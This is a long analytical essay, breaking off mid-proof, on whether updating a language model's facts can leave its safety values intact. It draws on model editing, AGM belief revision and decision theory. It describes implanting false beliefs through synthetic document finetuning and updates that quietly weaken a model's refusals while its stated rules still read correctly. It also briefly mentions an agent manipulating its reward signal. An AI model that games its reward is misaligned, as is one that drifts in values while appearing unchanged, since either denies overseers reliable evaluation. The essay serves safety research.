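# What minimal change should mean when updating an AI system's knowledge without disturbing its values

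## Editing facts in a language model and asking its values to stay fixed

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, until its predictions fit a large collection of documents. What the model can report about the world comes from those weights or from text that someone gives it. Developers also train the model to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help build a weapon. Facts go out of date much faster than rules of that kind, so developers would like to replace the facts and keep the behaviour. Two fields bear on whether developers can state this goal precisely enough to check an update against it: the engineering of model updates, and belief revision, the branch of logic and philosophy that studies how a rational agent should change its mind.

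### Why models need new facts

A model's training data end at a date called its knowledge cutoff. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, call the widening gap between the model's knowledge and the world after that date "continuous knowledge drift". The gap can open quickly. In their data, the title of richest person in the world changed hands six times between January 2024 and September 2025, once for a single day. Even new models lag behind events. Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest model on 1 September, but its standing instructions, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), give June 2026 as the end of its reliable knowledge. Anthropic instructs the model to flag whatever may have changed since and to point users to web search.

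Outdated knowledge in a language model can do harm. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri et al., 2026) collects 6,196 comparisons of cancer treatments from clinical studies published between 1960 and 2026. A typical entry records that one drug combination works less well than another for colon cancer in a particular setting. A model trained before that trial was published may keep recommending the worse treatment. Models also make errors that have nothing to do with outdated knowledge. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) gives the example of a model that answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia.

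Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, set aside the obvious remedy of correcting the training data and training again, because it is hard to find every sentence in a huge corpus that a changed fact affects, and training from scratch is far too expensive for a handful of facts. In their example, a model has learned that Eliud Kipchoge holds the marathon world record. When another runner breaks the record, the developer wants that one answer to change and nearly everything else to stay the same.

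### Three routes to an update

A knowledge update is any deliberate change to what a model takes to be true. Developers have three ways to make one.

Model editing changes a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer about one fact, while its other answers are meant to stay the same. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of a GPT model that recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location. They found evidence for a band of middle layers, and rewrote weights in a single layer so that the model would place the tower in Paris instead of Seattle. Later methods of this kind insert many facts at once or try to protect the model's existing knowledge. According to *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), long sequences of edits remain a fundamental difficulty for these methods.

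Further training is a less precise method. In one version, synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take some proposition for granted. The developer then trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary training text. The experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) typically used 40,000 such documents for each proposition. One set conveyed that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected. False propositions are convenient for testing because the model is unlikely to have believed them beforehand. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares how deeply a model comes to believe propositions implanted by this method, by prompting and by direct edits.

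Developers can also leave the weights alone and supply the fact as text when someone uses the model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in its version of 9 November, contains a short notice that the company suspended access to two other Anthropic models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge cutoff is the end of May, and according to the notice, the model "knows about them only from this notice". Retrieval systems automate this by searching a collection of documents and giving the model the relevant passages along with the question.

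The routes overlap. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe their system as model editing, though it leaves the original model's weights unchanged. It stores each correction in an external memory and uses a small second model whenever a question seems to concern one of them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines further training with supplied text, by training a model on documents that assume a fact, with the fact itself stated in the model's instructions. The route matters less to whether safety behaviour survives than one might expect, because text in a prompt can change how the model acts for as long as it is there, even though it cannot damage the weights.

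### Triples and the scope of an edit

Researchers in model editing usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, turning (s, r, o) into (s, r, o*). In practice, according to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), the developer picks a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", and changes the model's output from the old object to the new one.

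The subject-relation-object format is narrow, even for facts. Liu and colleagues add a timestamp as a fourth entry, because a question about the richest person in the world has no fixed answer without a date. A rule such as "do not help someone hurt others" fits the format even less well, because it covers an open-ended class of requests, most of which nobody has written down, and has no object to swap. The standard notation therefore specifies exactly what an edit should change but has no comparable way to specify the behaviour it should preserve.

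Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. Suppose an edit makes Boris Johnson the prime minister of the United Kingdom. A reworded version of the same question is in scope, and so is the true-or-false question of whether Theresa May is prime minister, although it does not mention Johnson. A question about which continent a mountain is on is out of scope. An edit should usually change in-scope answers as the new fact requires and leave out-of-scope answers as they were. Hard cases lie close to the boundary on either side. For example, correcting the class of one warship, the USS Lawrence, should not change the answer about another, the USS Sumner, even though the two questions look almost identical.

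Stating this demand formally turns out to be easy to get wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write θ for the original model, θ′ for the edited one and k for the piece of knowledge to change, and require that

θ′(k) ≠ θ(k), and θ′(k′) = θ(k′) for every k′ ≠ k.

Read literally, the second half of Zhang and colleagues' formula forbids too much. If a developer edits the identity of the American president, the answer to "Who is the First Lady?" has to change as well, though it is a different piece of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues want that answer to change and score methods on whether it does, which they call portability, so they cannot mean the formula quite literally. De Cao and colleagues give a better condition when they say that the edited model's prediction should differ from the original's only where one of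 the revised facts influences the input. The difficulty is then deciding which inputs a revised fact influences.

Sometimes nobody knows which other facts an edit should change. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if he or she no longer lived at 10 Downing Street. Several answers are possible, and the edit does not determine which is correct.

An update has locality if it changes only what bears on the updated fact. Researchers test this by asking the edited model about other things. Thede and colleagues pair each update with a question about a different disease and clinical setting within the same group of cancers, which is a demanding test because the two facts are similar but independent. Zhang and colleagues check whether the model's answers to unrelated questions are the same as before the edit, right or wrong, and also run edited models through general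 tests of commonsense, summarising, trivia and exam questions. A model could pass all these checks and yet no longer refuse to help with a poisoning. Under the definition of scope, that refusal is out of scope for an edit about the Space Needle, so locality covers it in principle, but a test set of facts does not check whether it has changed.

### Beliefs and what follows from them

Belief revision has more precise terms than "bears on" and "influences". Suppose Ana believes that the library closes at six every weekday and that today is Tuesday. These beliefs commit her to a third, that the library closes at six today, even if she has never thought about it. The third is a logical consequence of the first two because they cannot both be true while it is false. A belief set, written K, is a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences, so Ana's includes everything her beliefs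 commit her to. A belief set is infinite, and no person holds one in their head. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) therefore treats belief sets as idealised and distinguishes them from belief bases. Ana's belief base would contain only the sentences she accepts in their own right, which here are the ones about the weekday closing time and the day of the week.

Ana expects the library to be closed at seven, but she walks past then and sees it open. Her old beliefs can't all be true, so she has to give up at least one. Perhaps the library has new hours, or perhaps it is Saturday and she has lost track of the week. She can't tell by logic alone which belief should go. Seeing the library open gives her no reason to revise her opinion of the bus service or to doubt that stealing library books is wrong. Intuitively, a sensible change of mind is small and stays on the subject. Theorists of belief revision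 try to state this intuition as precise conditions. The best known are the AGM postulates, which grew out of a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

Since the early 2020s, researchers have described model editing as a case of the same problem. Hase and colleagues trace this framing to researchers who held in 2021 and 2022 that an updated model should remain logically consistent. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) still uses it, relating model editing and unlearning (removing something a model has learned) to the logicians' distinction between revising a belief and merely dropping one.

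The comparison needs a definition of "belief" that can apply to a network. One workable definition is that a model believes a sentence to the extent that its answers and actions are consistent with it across different wordings and situations. Belief then comes in degrees, which the classical theory does not allow. Even with this definition, Hase and colleagues doubt that the theory fits language models well. A model may express the beliefs of whichever character the context suggests, or it may be more like a database whose contents people curate, and there is no obvious single set of beliefs to revise in either case. This is a serious objection to the theory as a description of what networks do. It is a weaker objection to using the theory to specify what an update should achieve, since a specification can be exact even if no system meets it yet.

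### The question

A safety disposition is a stable tendency to act safely over a class of situations, for example by refusing to help someone hurt others. One worry is that an update might disturb such a disposition. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* warns that changing what a model knows could alter what it values, and advises, "Edit the belief, not the overall worldview." The advice is sound, but it gives developers no test for whether a given edit has followed it.

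A test would roughly specify a class of permitted updates and a list of safety dispositions, then require that a model with any disposition on the list still has it after any permitted update. Can a developer state this as a formal condition that is strong enough to protect something, and that an update can meet while the new fact still has its proper consequences?

The last clause causes most of the difficulty, because safe behaviour depends on facts. The November instructions for Claude Opus 5 tell the model to send people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, which has permanently closed. Under a condition that froze the old response, the model would have kept sending people in distress to a closed helpline. The edit should preserve the model's tendency to direct people to help that exists. The same document's rule on weapons applies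 however the user frames the request, and news about export controls should not change it. A useful condition must allow the change of helpline and forbid any weakening of the weapons rule, and it must do so by a principle rather than a list of cases.

### Three readings of "minimal"

Developers and logicians both ask for a minimal change, and they can mean three different things by it.

On the weight reading, an update is minimal if it changes the network's weights as little as possible. Zhu and colleagues trained on the new facts while capping how far the weights could move. They wanted to limit the damage to the unmodified facts, but checking those facts throughout training took too much computation, so they used distance as a stand-in.

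The output reading asks for the fewest changed answers on inputs outside the edit's scope. De Cao and colleagues adopted it and explicitly rejected a cap on weight changes, arguing that a network is so non-linear that a tiny change in its weights may alter the output for many inputs. Their method therefore constrains the predictions and lets the weights move as far as necessary. They also wanted a company that has analysed and tested a model at length to be able to rely on those results after an edit. Because nobody can compare two models on every possible input, the constraint applies only to a sample. The output reading also counts every changed answer equally, so an edit that altered a thousand answers about football transfers would look worse than one that altered a single answer, even if that answer now explained how to make a nerve agent.

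On the belief reading, an update is minimal if the model gives up only the beliefs that the new fact requires it to give up and keeps its values. The number of changed answers is then a poor guide, since learning of a new president should change hundreds of answers, while losing a safety disposition might change very few. This reading is the closest to what developers want when they ask for an update that leaves a model's character alone. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can read a model's beliefs from its weights, let alone its values, and the available evidence is largely the same sampled answers that the output reading relies on.

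## Which changes in behaviour count as a change of values

To check that an update left a model's values alone, a developer first needs to know what would count as changing them. One candidate for what to hold fixed is a set of sentences about what is right, such as "refuse requests for help in hurting people". Another is a ranking of possible outcomes from better to worse, which decision theorists usually express as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Behaviour, meaning how the model responds to requests, is the simplest candidate and the only one anyone can observe directly, but it is the worst choice because safe behaviour should change when the facts change.

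### The same utilities can call for different behaviour

Suppose that an assistant values helping a user at 1 and counts any resulting harm as −100, while refusing is worth 0. If p is the probability that its help leads to harm, the expected utility of helping is

1 − 100p.

At p = 0.001, the value of helping is 0.9, so the assistant should help. Then it learns that the product the user is asking about is far more dangerous than it had thought, and p rises to 0.1. The value of helping falls to −9, so the assistant should refuse. Its utilities have not changed, but an evaluator who compared only its answers would see it switch from helping to refusing, and might well report that its values had shifted.

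Missing a change of values because behaviour stayed the same is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose the assistant accepts the new probability and goes on helping. If helping is still worth 1, then helping at p = 0.1 makes sense only if the assistant now gives harm a weight of less than 10. It has come to care less about harm, but a comparison of its answers before and after the update would miss this. An evaluator can tell from the answers alone only whether the probability of harm times its weight exceeds the benefit, and can't recover the weight without knowing what the assistant believes.

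Lang and van der Torre make a similar point without numbers in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*. Someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. There are four possible states, depending on whether the person eats and whether the fish is fresh. Before and after the news, the person ranks eating fresh sushi first, not eating second, and eating old sushi last. The news changes only how plausible each state is. The person used to prefer eating because the most plausible state in which they ate was one with fresh fish. Now it is one with old fish, so they prefer not to eat.

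Lang and van der Torre point out that whether the preferences "really" changed depends partly on the language used to describe outcomes. A language with a word for eating but none for freshness can distinguish only two states, and the person's ranking of them has reversed. Preferences stay fixed under learning only if the descriptions of outcomes are detailed enough to include the fact that changed. "The model explains how to make compound C" is therefore a bad description to attach a value to, because the value depends on what C does to people, which the description omits.

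A preference ordering over fully described outcomes is, in principle, the best account of what an update should leave unchanged. It is hard to use because nobody writes a utility function into a language model. Sentences are easier to work with, and belief revision deals with them.

### A system with four beliefs

Take a small system that believes four sentences:

- m: A is the mayor.
- h: Compound C is harmless.
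- s: The system may give out instructions for making C.
- r: The system must refuse requests for help in hurting people.

The system believes that it may give out the instructions (s) only because it believes that C is harmless (h). The belief that if h, then s, written h → s, connects the two. This is a bridge belief, one that connects a matter of fact with what may or may not be done.

Now the system learns that A is not the mayor (¬m, read "not m"), or that C is not harmless (¬h). The wanted results are these:

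| The system learns | It should give up | It should keep |
|---|---|---|
| ¬m | m | h, s, r |
| ¬h | h, s | m, r |

Both s and r are sentences about conduct. A requirement that let facts change but froze every sentence about conduct would give the wrong result in the second row, because the system would keep giving instructions for a substance that was harmful according to its own knowledge. Allowing any sentence about conduct to be dropped whenever a fact changed would leave r unprotected. The formal problem is to find a general principle that distinguishes s from r.

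Giving up s is weaker than believing ¬s. The news that C is harmful does not by itself forbid the system to explain how to make it, and chemistry textbooks explain how to make many harmful substances. If the system's default is to refuse whatever it has no permission for, it will refuse every request about C. If its default is to allow whatever is not forbidden, it will refuse only where r applies. But r now applies more often, because the system will sometimes read a request for C as a request for help in hurting someone, which it had no reason to do while it thought C harmless. So r produces more refusals without changing, much as fixed utilities did in the calculation above.

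### Lewis's argument against treating desires as beliefs

The table depends on the assumption that new information about the world can leave r unchanged. This is easy to accept on the view associated with David Hume, that beliefs and desires are separate states and no belief rationally requires a desire. It is less obvious if valuing something consists in believing it is good. In the four-belief system, r is another sentence the system holds true, and it seems as open to revision in light of new information as m is.

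Lewis (2009), in *Desire as belief*, a paper first published in 1988, takes Hume's side and tries to refute one version of the opposing view. Lewis gave a simpler form of the argument in 1996. Write P(A) for an agent's degree of belief in a proposition A, and V(A) for how strongly the agent desires A, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Write A° for the proposition that A is good. The argument, as Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate it, needs three premises:

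- **Desire-as-belief:** V(A) = P(A°), for every A, both before and after the agent learns something.
- **Conditioning:** on learning E, the agent's new degree of belief in any X is P(X | E), its old degree of belief in X on the assumption that E is true.
- **Invariance:** learning that A is true does not change how strongly the agent desires A. In symbols, V_A(A) = V(A), where the subscript marks the agent's state after learning A.

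Suppose the agent learns A. By desire-as-belief and conditioning, its desire for A is now P(A° | A). By invariance, that desire is the same as before, which was P(A°). So

P(A° | A) = P(A°).

In other words, A and A° have to be probabilistically independent, so the truth of A can't be evidence about whether A is good. An agent might start out that way but will not stay so. Let A be "the town builds a bypass", and suppose the agent gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of A or not-A with A° or not-A°. Then P(A°) and P(A° | A) are both 1/2, as required. A reliable friend now says that either the town will build the bypass or building it would be good, or both. The agent rules out the combination in which both are false, and each of the other three rises to 1/3. P(A°) is now 2/3, while P(A° | A) is still 1/2. A and A° are no longer independent, so the premises can't all hold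 for this agent.

Lewis rejected desire-as-belief and kept conditioning and invariance. Conditioning is the standard rule for learning from evidence, and few of his critics want to give it up. Invariance needs more defence. Lewis argued that invariance holds for every proposition if it holds for completely specified possibilities, and that a completely specified possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good. Anyone evaluating the possibility applies that hypothesis. In Lewis's example, pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever. He says he values this possibility highly, on its own terms, and gives it almost no credence.

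### Keeping facts and values apart

The reply that bears most directly on model updates comes from Bradley and List. They build each possible world out of a factual state f and an evaluative state e, and they consider agents whose degree of belief in a world is the product of two separate degrees of belief:

P(f, e) = P_F(f) × P_E(e).

For a purely factual proposition p and a purely evaluative one q, it follows that P(q | p) = P(p)P(q)/P(p) = P(q). Learning a purely factual proposition therefore cannot change such an agent's purely evaluative beliefs. The friend's remark about the bypass causes a problem because it mixes fact and evaluation. If the agent learns only factual propositions, desire-as-belief, conditioning and invariance are consistent.

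If the facts settle what is good, as some theories of ethics hold, then factual and evaluative states cannot vary independently. Bradley and List answer that an agent who does not know the correct ethical theory can still regard many evaluative states as possible given the same facts. That seems right for a theory of rational belief, but it makes the insulation between the two kinds of state depend partly on the agent's uncertainty about ethics.

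In the four-belief system, r could have this protection. The permission s could not, because the bridge belief h → s makes s more probable if h is true than if it is false. It also should not, since s is meant to fall when h does. Bradley and List hold more generally that nobody should expect evaluations to survive learning where facts and values are correlated. Someone who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump may prefer athletic merit to depend on jumping, but may prefer it to depend on running after learning that they will run well after all. Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

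So values can be insulated from facts if the agent treats the value in question as independent of the facts, and if what it learns is purely factual. The second condition is hard to meet for a language model, because much ordinary writing mixes facts with evaluations. For example, a news article may report a drug's approval and present it as welcome. The articles used in synthetic document finetuning could easily mix the two in the same way.

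Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, attack invariance itself. Lewis worked within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. A tautology T, such as "it will rain or it won't", is no news at all, so its desirability should not change when the agent learns something. Jeffrey's theory also requires that, for any B,

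V(T) = V(B)P(B) + V(¬B)P(¬B).

As P(B) approaches 1, the last term disappears and V(B) approaches V(T). Someone almost certain to survive the day would not be excited to hear that they will. Desirability therefore depends on what the agent believes, contrary to invariance. But Stefánsson and Bradley point out that the ordering of worlds from better to worse need not change. V(B) changes because the scale is anchored to the tautology. If a developer could measure the desirability a model assigns to an outcome, and the figure fell after an update, they would have to rule out this explanation before concluding that the model's values had changed.

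Other philosophers revise the thesis under attack. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person desires things to the degree of their expected goodness, which allows for degrees of goodness. Some such change seems necessary anyway. In an example from Stefánsson and Bradley, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall out of a boat. Saving Ann would almost certainly be good, and saving both would be about twice as desirable, but no probability can be twice one that is already close to 1. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's version can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

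Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that Lewis's opponent could adopt a causal version of decision theory, or reply that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis wrongly assumes A and A° are logically separate. If desire-as-belief is true, Campbell argues, P(A°) must equal the probability of a good outcome given A. Assuming A a second time doesn't change that probability, so A and A° are always probabilistically independent. This requires a proposition A° whose probability always matches that conditional probability. Lewis had argued in the 1970s that no general method can supply such propositions, but this result remains controversial.

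Another way around Lewis's proof would be worrying if a developer relied on it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, observe that the proof keeps the proposition A° fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If "good" depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, A° can change along with the beliefs, and the contradiction does not arise. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because without further constraints some proposition nearly always has the right probability. Hájek and Pettit respond that several respectable ethical theories do make "good" or "right" depend on the agent in this way. They may be right, but a model built like this could keep the sentence "do only what is good" through every update while what the sentence requires changed.

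### How preferences and laws change

Learning is only one way for preferences to change. Lang and van der Torre distinguish it from cases in which the world changes, the agent changes, or the preferences change by themselves. If a person who wanted a walk stays in because it has started to rain, the world has changed, but their ranking of walks in sun and rain stays the same. If a person grows tired of their favourite mustard, no new information explains the change. A knowledge update is supposed to work like learning, where new information does explain a change in preference. If a model loses a safety disposition that the new fact has no bearing on, the change is more like growing tired of the mustard.

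Lang and van der Torre's formal model gives an agent two orderings of possible worlds, by how normal or plausible they are and by how good they are. Learning changes only the plausibility ordering, so it cannot change the agent's values in the sense of an ordering by goodness. But a careless way of revising beliefs can still change what the agent wants. Suppose someone prefers a picnic to an ordinary evening at home, and would like a surprise visit from an old friend at home best of all, but thinks such a visit very unlikely. They then learn that the picnic is going ahead. If their method of revision now treats every way of staying at home as equally implausible, the surprise visit becomes as plausible as the ordinary evening, and an optimist who compares best cases will start to wish that the picnic were off. Lang and van der Torre prove that this cannot happen if revision preserves the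 order of plausibility among the cases where the news is true, and also among the cases where it is false, at least when the agent compares the most plausible cases on each side.

They also state a condition that resembles locality. If the agent would have expected α whether or not φ was true, learning α should not disturb its preference for φ. This is sensible, but it covers only information the agent already expected, and developers update a model when its old belief was wrong. In the four-belief system, ¬m is unexpected whatever the system believes about C, so the condition does not apply to the simplest update in the table.

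In other models the input is itself a preference. Sven Ove Hansson's model, which is based on AGM, lets an agent accept "A is better than B" and then adjust its other preferences to stay consistent. An agent who ranked B above C and C above A must also give up at least one of those rankings. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff compares Hansson's approach with a Bayesian one by Richard Bradley and argues that the Bayesian model is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change. Models that take preferences as input suit a developer who changes values on purpose. They also show why an accidental change might not stay small, since keeping preferences consistent can require changing others.

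Norms have been part of belief revision from the start. Alchourrón and Makinson studied legal codes before they worked with Gärdenfors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the AGM theory partly to their legal research, which includes *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981). Legal examples are useful because a legal code, like a model's beliefs, mixes rules of conduct with definitions and statements of fact. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) describes a regulation under which Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and the federal administration must be in the capital. A legislator then adds that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. As with Ana's beliefs about the library, at least one of the old rules must be given up, and logic does not determine which.

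Developers worry mostly about factual updates that disturb values, but an instruction about conduct can also disturb factual beliefs. For example, a developer might tell the four-belief system ¬s, that it may not give out instructions for C. Since h and h → s together imply s, the system has to give up one of them. If it gives up h, the instruction has changed its opinion about chemistry.

Maranhão and colleagues also compare two legal codes that forbid exactly the same acts. In the first, the age limit of a prohibition follows from a general definition, under which people become legally competent at 14. The second contains the same definition but also lists the age limit of 14 as a separate rule. If the legislator raises the age of competence to 16, the limit in the first code rises to 16, while the second code may keep its explicit limit of 14. Similarly, a system that believes h and h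 → s has the same belief set as one that believes h and s independently, because each pair of sentences implies the other. The belief set does not record that the first system believes s only because of h, so a theory that works on belief sets needs something more to produce the second row of the table.

The law also shows how a rule can keep its wording but stop protecting what it once did. In a simplified version of the Brazilian rules that Maranhão and colleagues discuss, police need an interception order to intercept communications but only a search order to examine property. In 2014 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held that a WhatsApp conversation stored on a seized phone counted as written communication. In 2016 it held that stored messages were just data, which a search order covers. Neither rule about police powers had changed, but the police could now read the messages with only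 a search order. Legal theorists distinguish constitutive rules, which define what counts as what, from regulative rules, which demand, forbid or permit something. An update could likewise leave r in place but change what the system counts as hurting people. The system would still recite r correctly, so a test of its stated principles would not detect the change.

### When the terms of a utility function disappear

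An ordering over outcomes has the same problem, because outcomes need descriptions. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose utility function refers to entities in its model of the world, or ontology, and which then adopts a better model that lacks those entities. In de Blanc's example, an agent that uses classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The old utility function now assigns no value to any state the agent can describe, even though the agent has not acquired a different goal.

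Updating who the mayor is does not create this difficulty, but updating the chemistry might. If "compound C" turned out to be two substances that chemists had failed to distinguish, one harmless and the other poisonous, then h would be true of only one, and the system could not apply s until someone specified which substance s was about.

One way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc objects that designers care about what happens in the world, that a reward signal is only a proxy for that, and that the agent may try to manipulate the signal. De Blanc proposes translating the utility function instead. Suppose U assigns values to the states of the old ontology O₀, and φ maps each state of the new ontology O₁ to an old state or a probability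 distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state by applying φ and then U.

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the ontologies, one in each direction, that make their predictions match as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state from the new ontology into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new ontology gives directly. The two ontologies should also predict nearly the same observations. De Blanc measures the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the maps that minimize the total.

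The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle square almost equally between the old second and third squares. The translated utility is 1 for the rightmost square and 0 for the rest, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end.

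That is the intuitive answer, but the case is easy, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions throughout, and it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. A more important limitation for values is that the translation depends only on how states lead to one another and what the agent observes in them. If two hidden states play the same part in that structure, the method can swap them without making the match between the models any worse, even if the utility function ranks one far above the other. An agent that wanted a distant stranger to be free of pain, but could never observe or affect whether they were, might want the stranger to suffer after the translation.

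## What the AGM postulates require of a revision

The table for the four-belief system gives the right answer for two pieces of news, but a developer would rather have conditions, such as the AGM postulates, that apply to any belief set and any news. The postulates treat revision as a function that takes a belief set K and a sentence φ, the input, and returns a new belief set K\*φ. They rule out some functions without specifying how to calculate K\*φ, so a developer needs to know whether every remaining function would treat r properly.

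The postulates refer to a simpler operation called expansion. The expansion K+φ adds φ to K, along with everything that follows from the two together, and removes nothing. If φ contradicts K, then K+φ is inconsistent, and in classical logic an inconsistent belief set contains every sentence.

### The eight postulates

In the table, ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is contained in", ∧ means "and", and ≡ means "is logically equivalent to". The symbols follow Aravanis's *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025).

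| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*φ is a belief set | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | φ ∈ K\*φ | The agent accepts the input. |
| Inclusion | K\*φ ⊆ K+φ | The agent believes nothing beyond what K and the input jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K+φ ⊆ K\*φ | If the input does not contradict K, the agent loses nothing. |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K\*φ | Only a self-contradictory input can make the result inconsistent. |
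| Extensionality | If φ ≡ ψ, then K\*φ = K\*ψ | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K\*(φ∧ψ) ⊆ (K\*φ)+ψ | Learning φ and ψ together yields no more than learning φ and then adding ψ. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K\*φ, then (K\*φ)+ψ ⊆ K\*(φ∧ψ) | It also yields no less, if ψ is compatible with K\*φ. |

The first six postulates are basic and the last two are supplementary. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) explains that they are motivated by the idea that information is valuable, so an agent should not lose any unnecessarily. Gärdenfors also says that the amount of information lost is hard to define, and none of the eight postulates includes a measure of it.

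The supplementary postulates cover information that arrives in parts. Suppose Ana learns that the library is open at seven, and her revised beliefs don't settle whether its café is open too. If she then hears that the café is open, she can add this without giving up any beliefs. The supplementary postulates require her to end up with the same beliefs if she hears both things at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Rott proved that, given the six basic postulates, the supplementary ones are equivalent to requiring that K\*(φ or ψ) be K\*φ, K\*ψ, or the beliefs that those two share. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, leaves out the supplementary postulates because he finds no "strong intuitive reason" for them.

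### Ranking possible worlds

The postulates are easier to picture in terms of possible worlds. A possible world here assigns true or false to each letter of the language, so the letters m, h, s and r give 2⁴ = 16 worlds. [φ] is the set of worlds where φ is true, and [K] is the set of worlds where everything in K is true. The more an agent believes, the fewer worlds are in [K]. The four-belief system's beliefs determine whether each letter is true or false, so its [K] contains only the world where all four sentences are true.

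In this picture, the six basic postulates require the agent to move to some of the worlds in [φ], and to at least one if there are any. If some worlds in [K] are also in [φ], it must move to exactly those.

All eight postulates together require more order. The agent must behave as if it ranked all worlds by plausibility, with ties allowed and the worlds in [K] at the top. Then

[K\*φ] = the most plausible worlds in [φ].

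Adam Grove's 1988 model ranks possible worlds by plausibility, as nested spheres around [K], the set of worlds where all the agent's current beliefs are true. To revise by an input φ, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where φ is true, and then believes whatever is true in all the φ-worlds in that sphere. A revision satisfies the eight postulates exactly when it comes from such a ranking. The postulates require only that the ranking put [K] first.

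### What a new fact cannot remove

Suppose the language has a fifth letter, b, for "the town has a new bridge", and the system has no opinion about it. [K] now contains two worlds, one with the bridge and one without. When the system learns b, it discards the world without the bridge and keeps m, h, s and r. Inclusion and Vacuity together make K\*φ equal to K+φ for any input φ that is consistent with K. Learning a new fact like b therefore cannot remove r or any other value sentence, however the agent ranks its worlds.

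This guarantee covers only the sentence φ, and a real source usually conveys more. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, describe someone trekking in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston and may also learn from this that cable television is available in Nepal. Revision theory assumes that an input carries no such extra information. Thousands of synthetic documents written to convey φ will carry a lot of extra information, some of which may contradict K even if φ does not.

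Vacuity can also preserve too many beliefs. Suppose the system learns that the manufacturer of compound C forged its safety tests. A compound with forged tests could still be harmless, so the news does not contradict h, and Vacuity makes the system keep both h and s. A sensible agent would at least suspend judgement about h. The postulates allow this only if the news contradicts something in K, such as a belief that the tests were genuine.

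The postulates also do not protect r from an input that denies it, because Success requires the system to accept ¬r when that is the input. A developer who wants to exempt r from revision has to weaken Success.

### Trivial revision

The guarantee lapses when the input contradicts K, as it does in both rows of the table for the four-belief system. Write Cn(φ) for φ and all its logical consequences. Trivial revision is the following rule:

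- If φ is consistent with K, then K\*φ = K+φ.
- If φ contradicts K, then K\*φ = Cn(φ).

When new information φ contradicts an agent's belief set K, trivial revision keeps only φ and its logical consequences. This satisfies the basic AGM postulates. The result is a belief set that contains φ, adds nothing beyond K+φ (the expansion of K by φ), is consistent whenever φ is, and does not depend on the wording of φ. The vacuity postulate applies only if φ is consistent with K, and in that case trivial revision is the same as expansion.

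The supplementary postulates do not exclude it either. There are three cases:

- If φ contradicts K, so does φ∧ψ. Then K\*(φ∧ψ) is Cn(φ∧ψ), which is exactly what the agent gets by adding ψ to Cn(φ).
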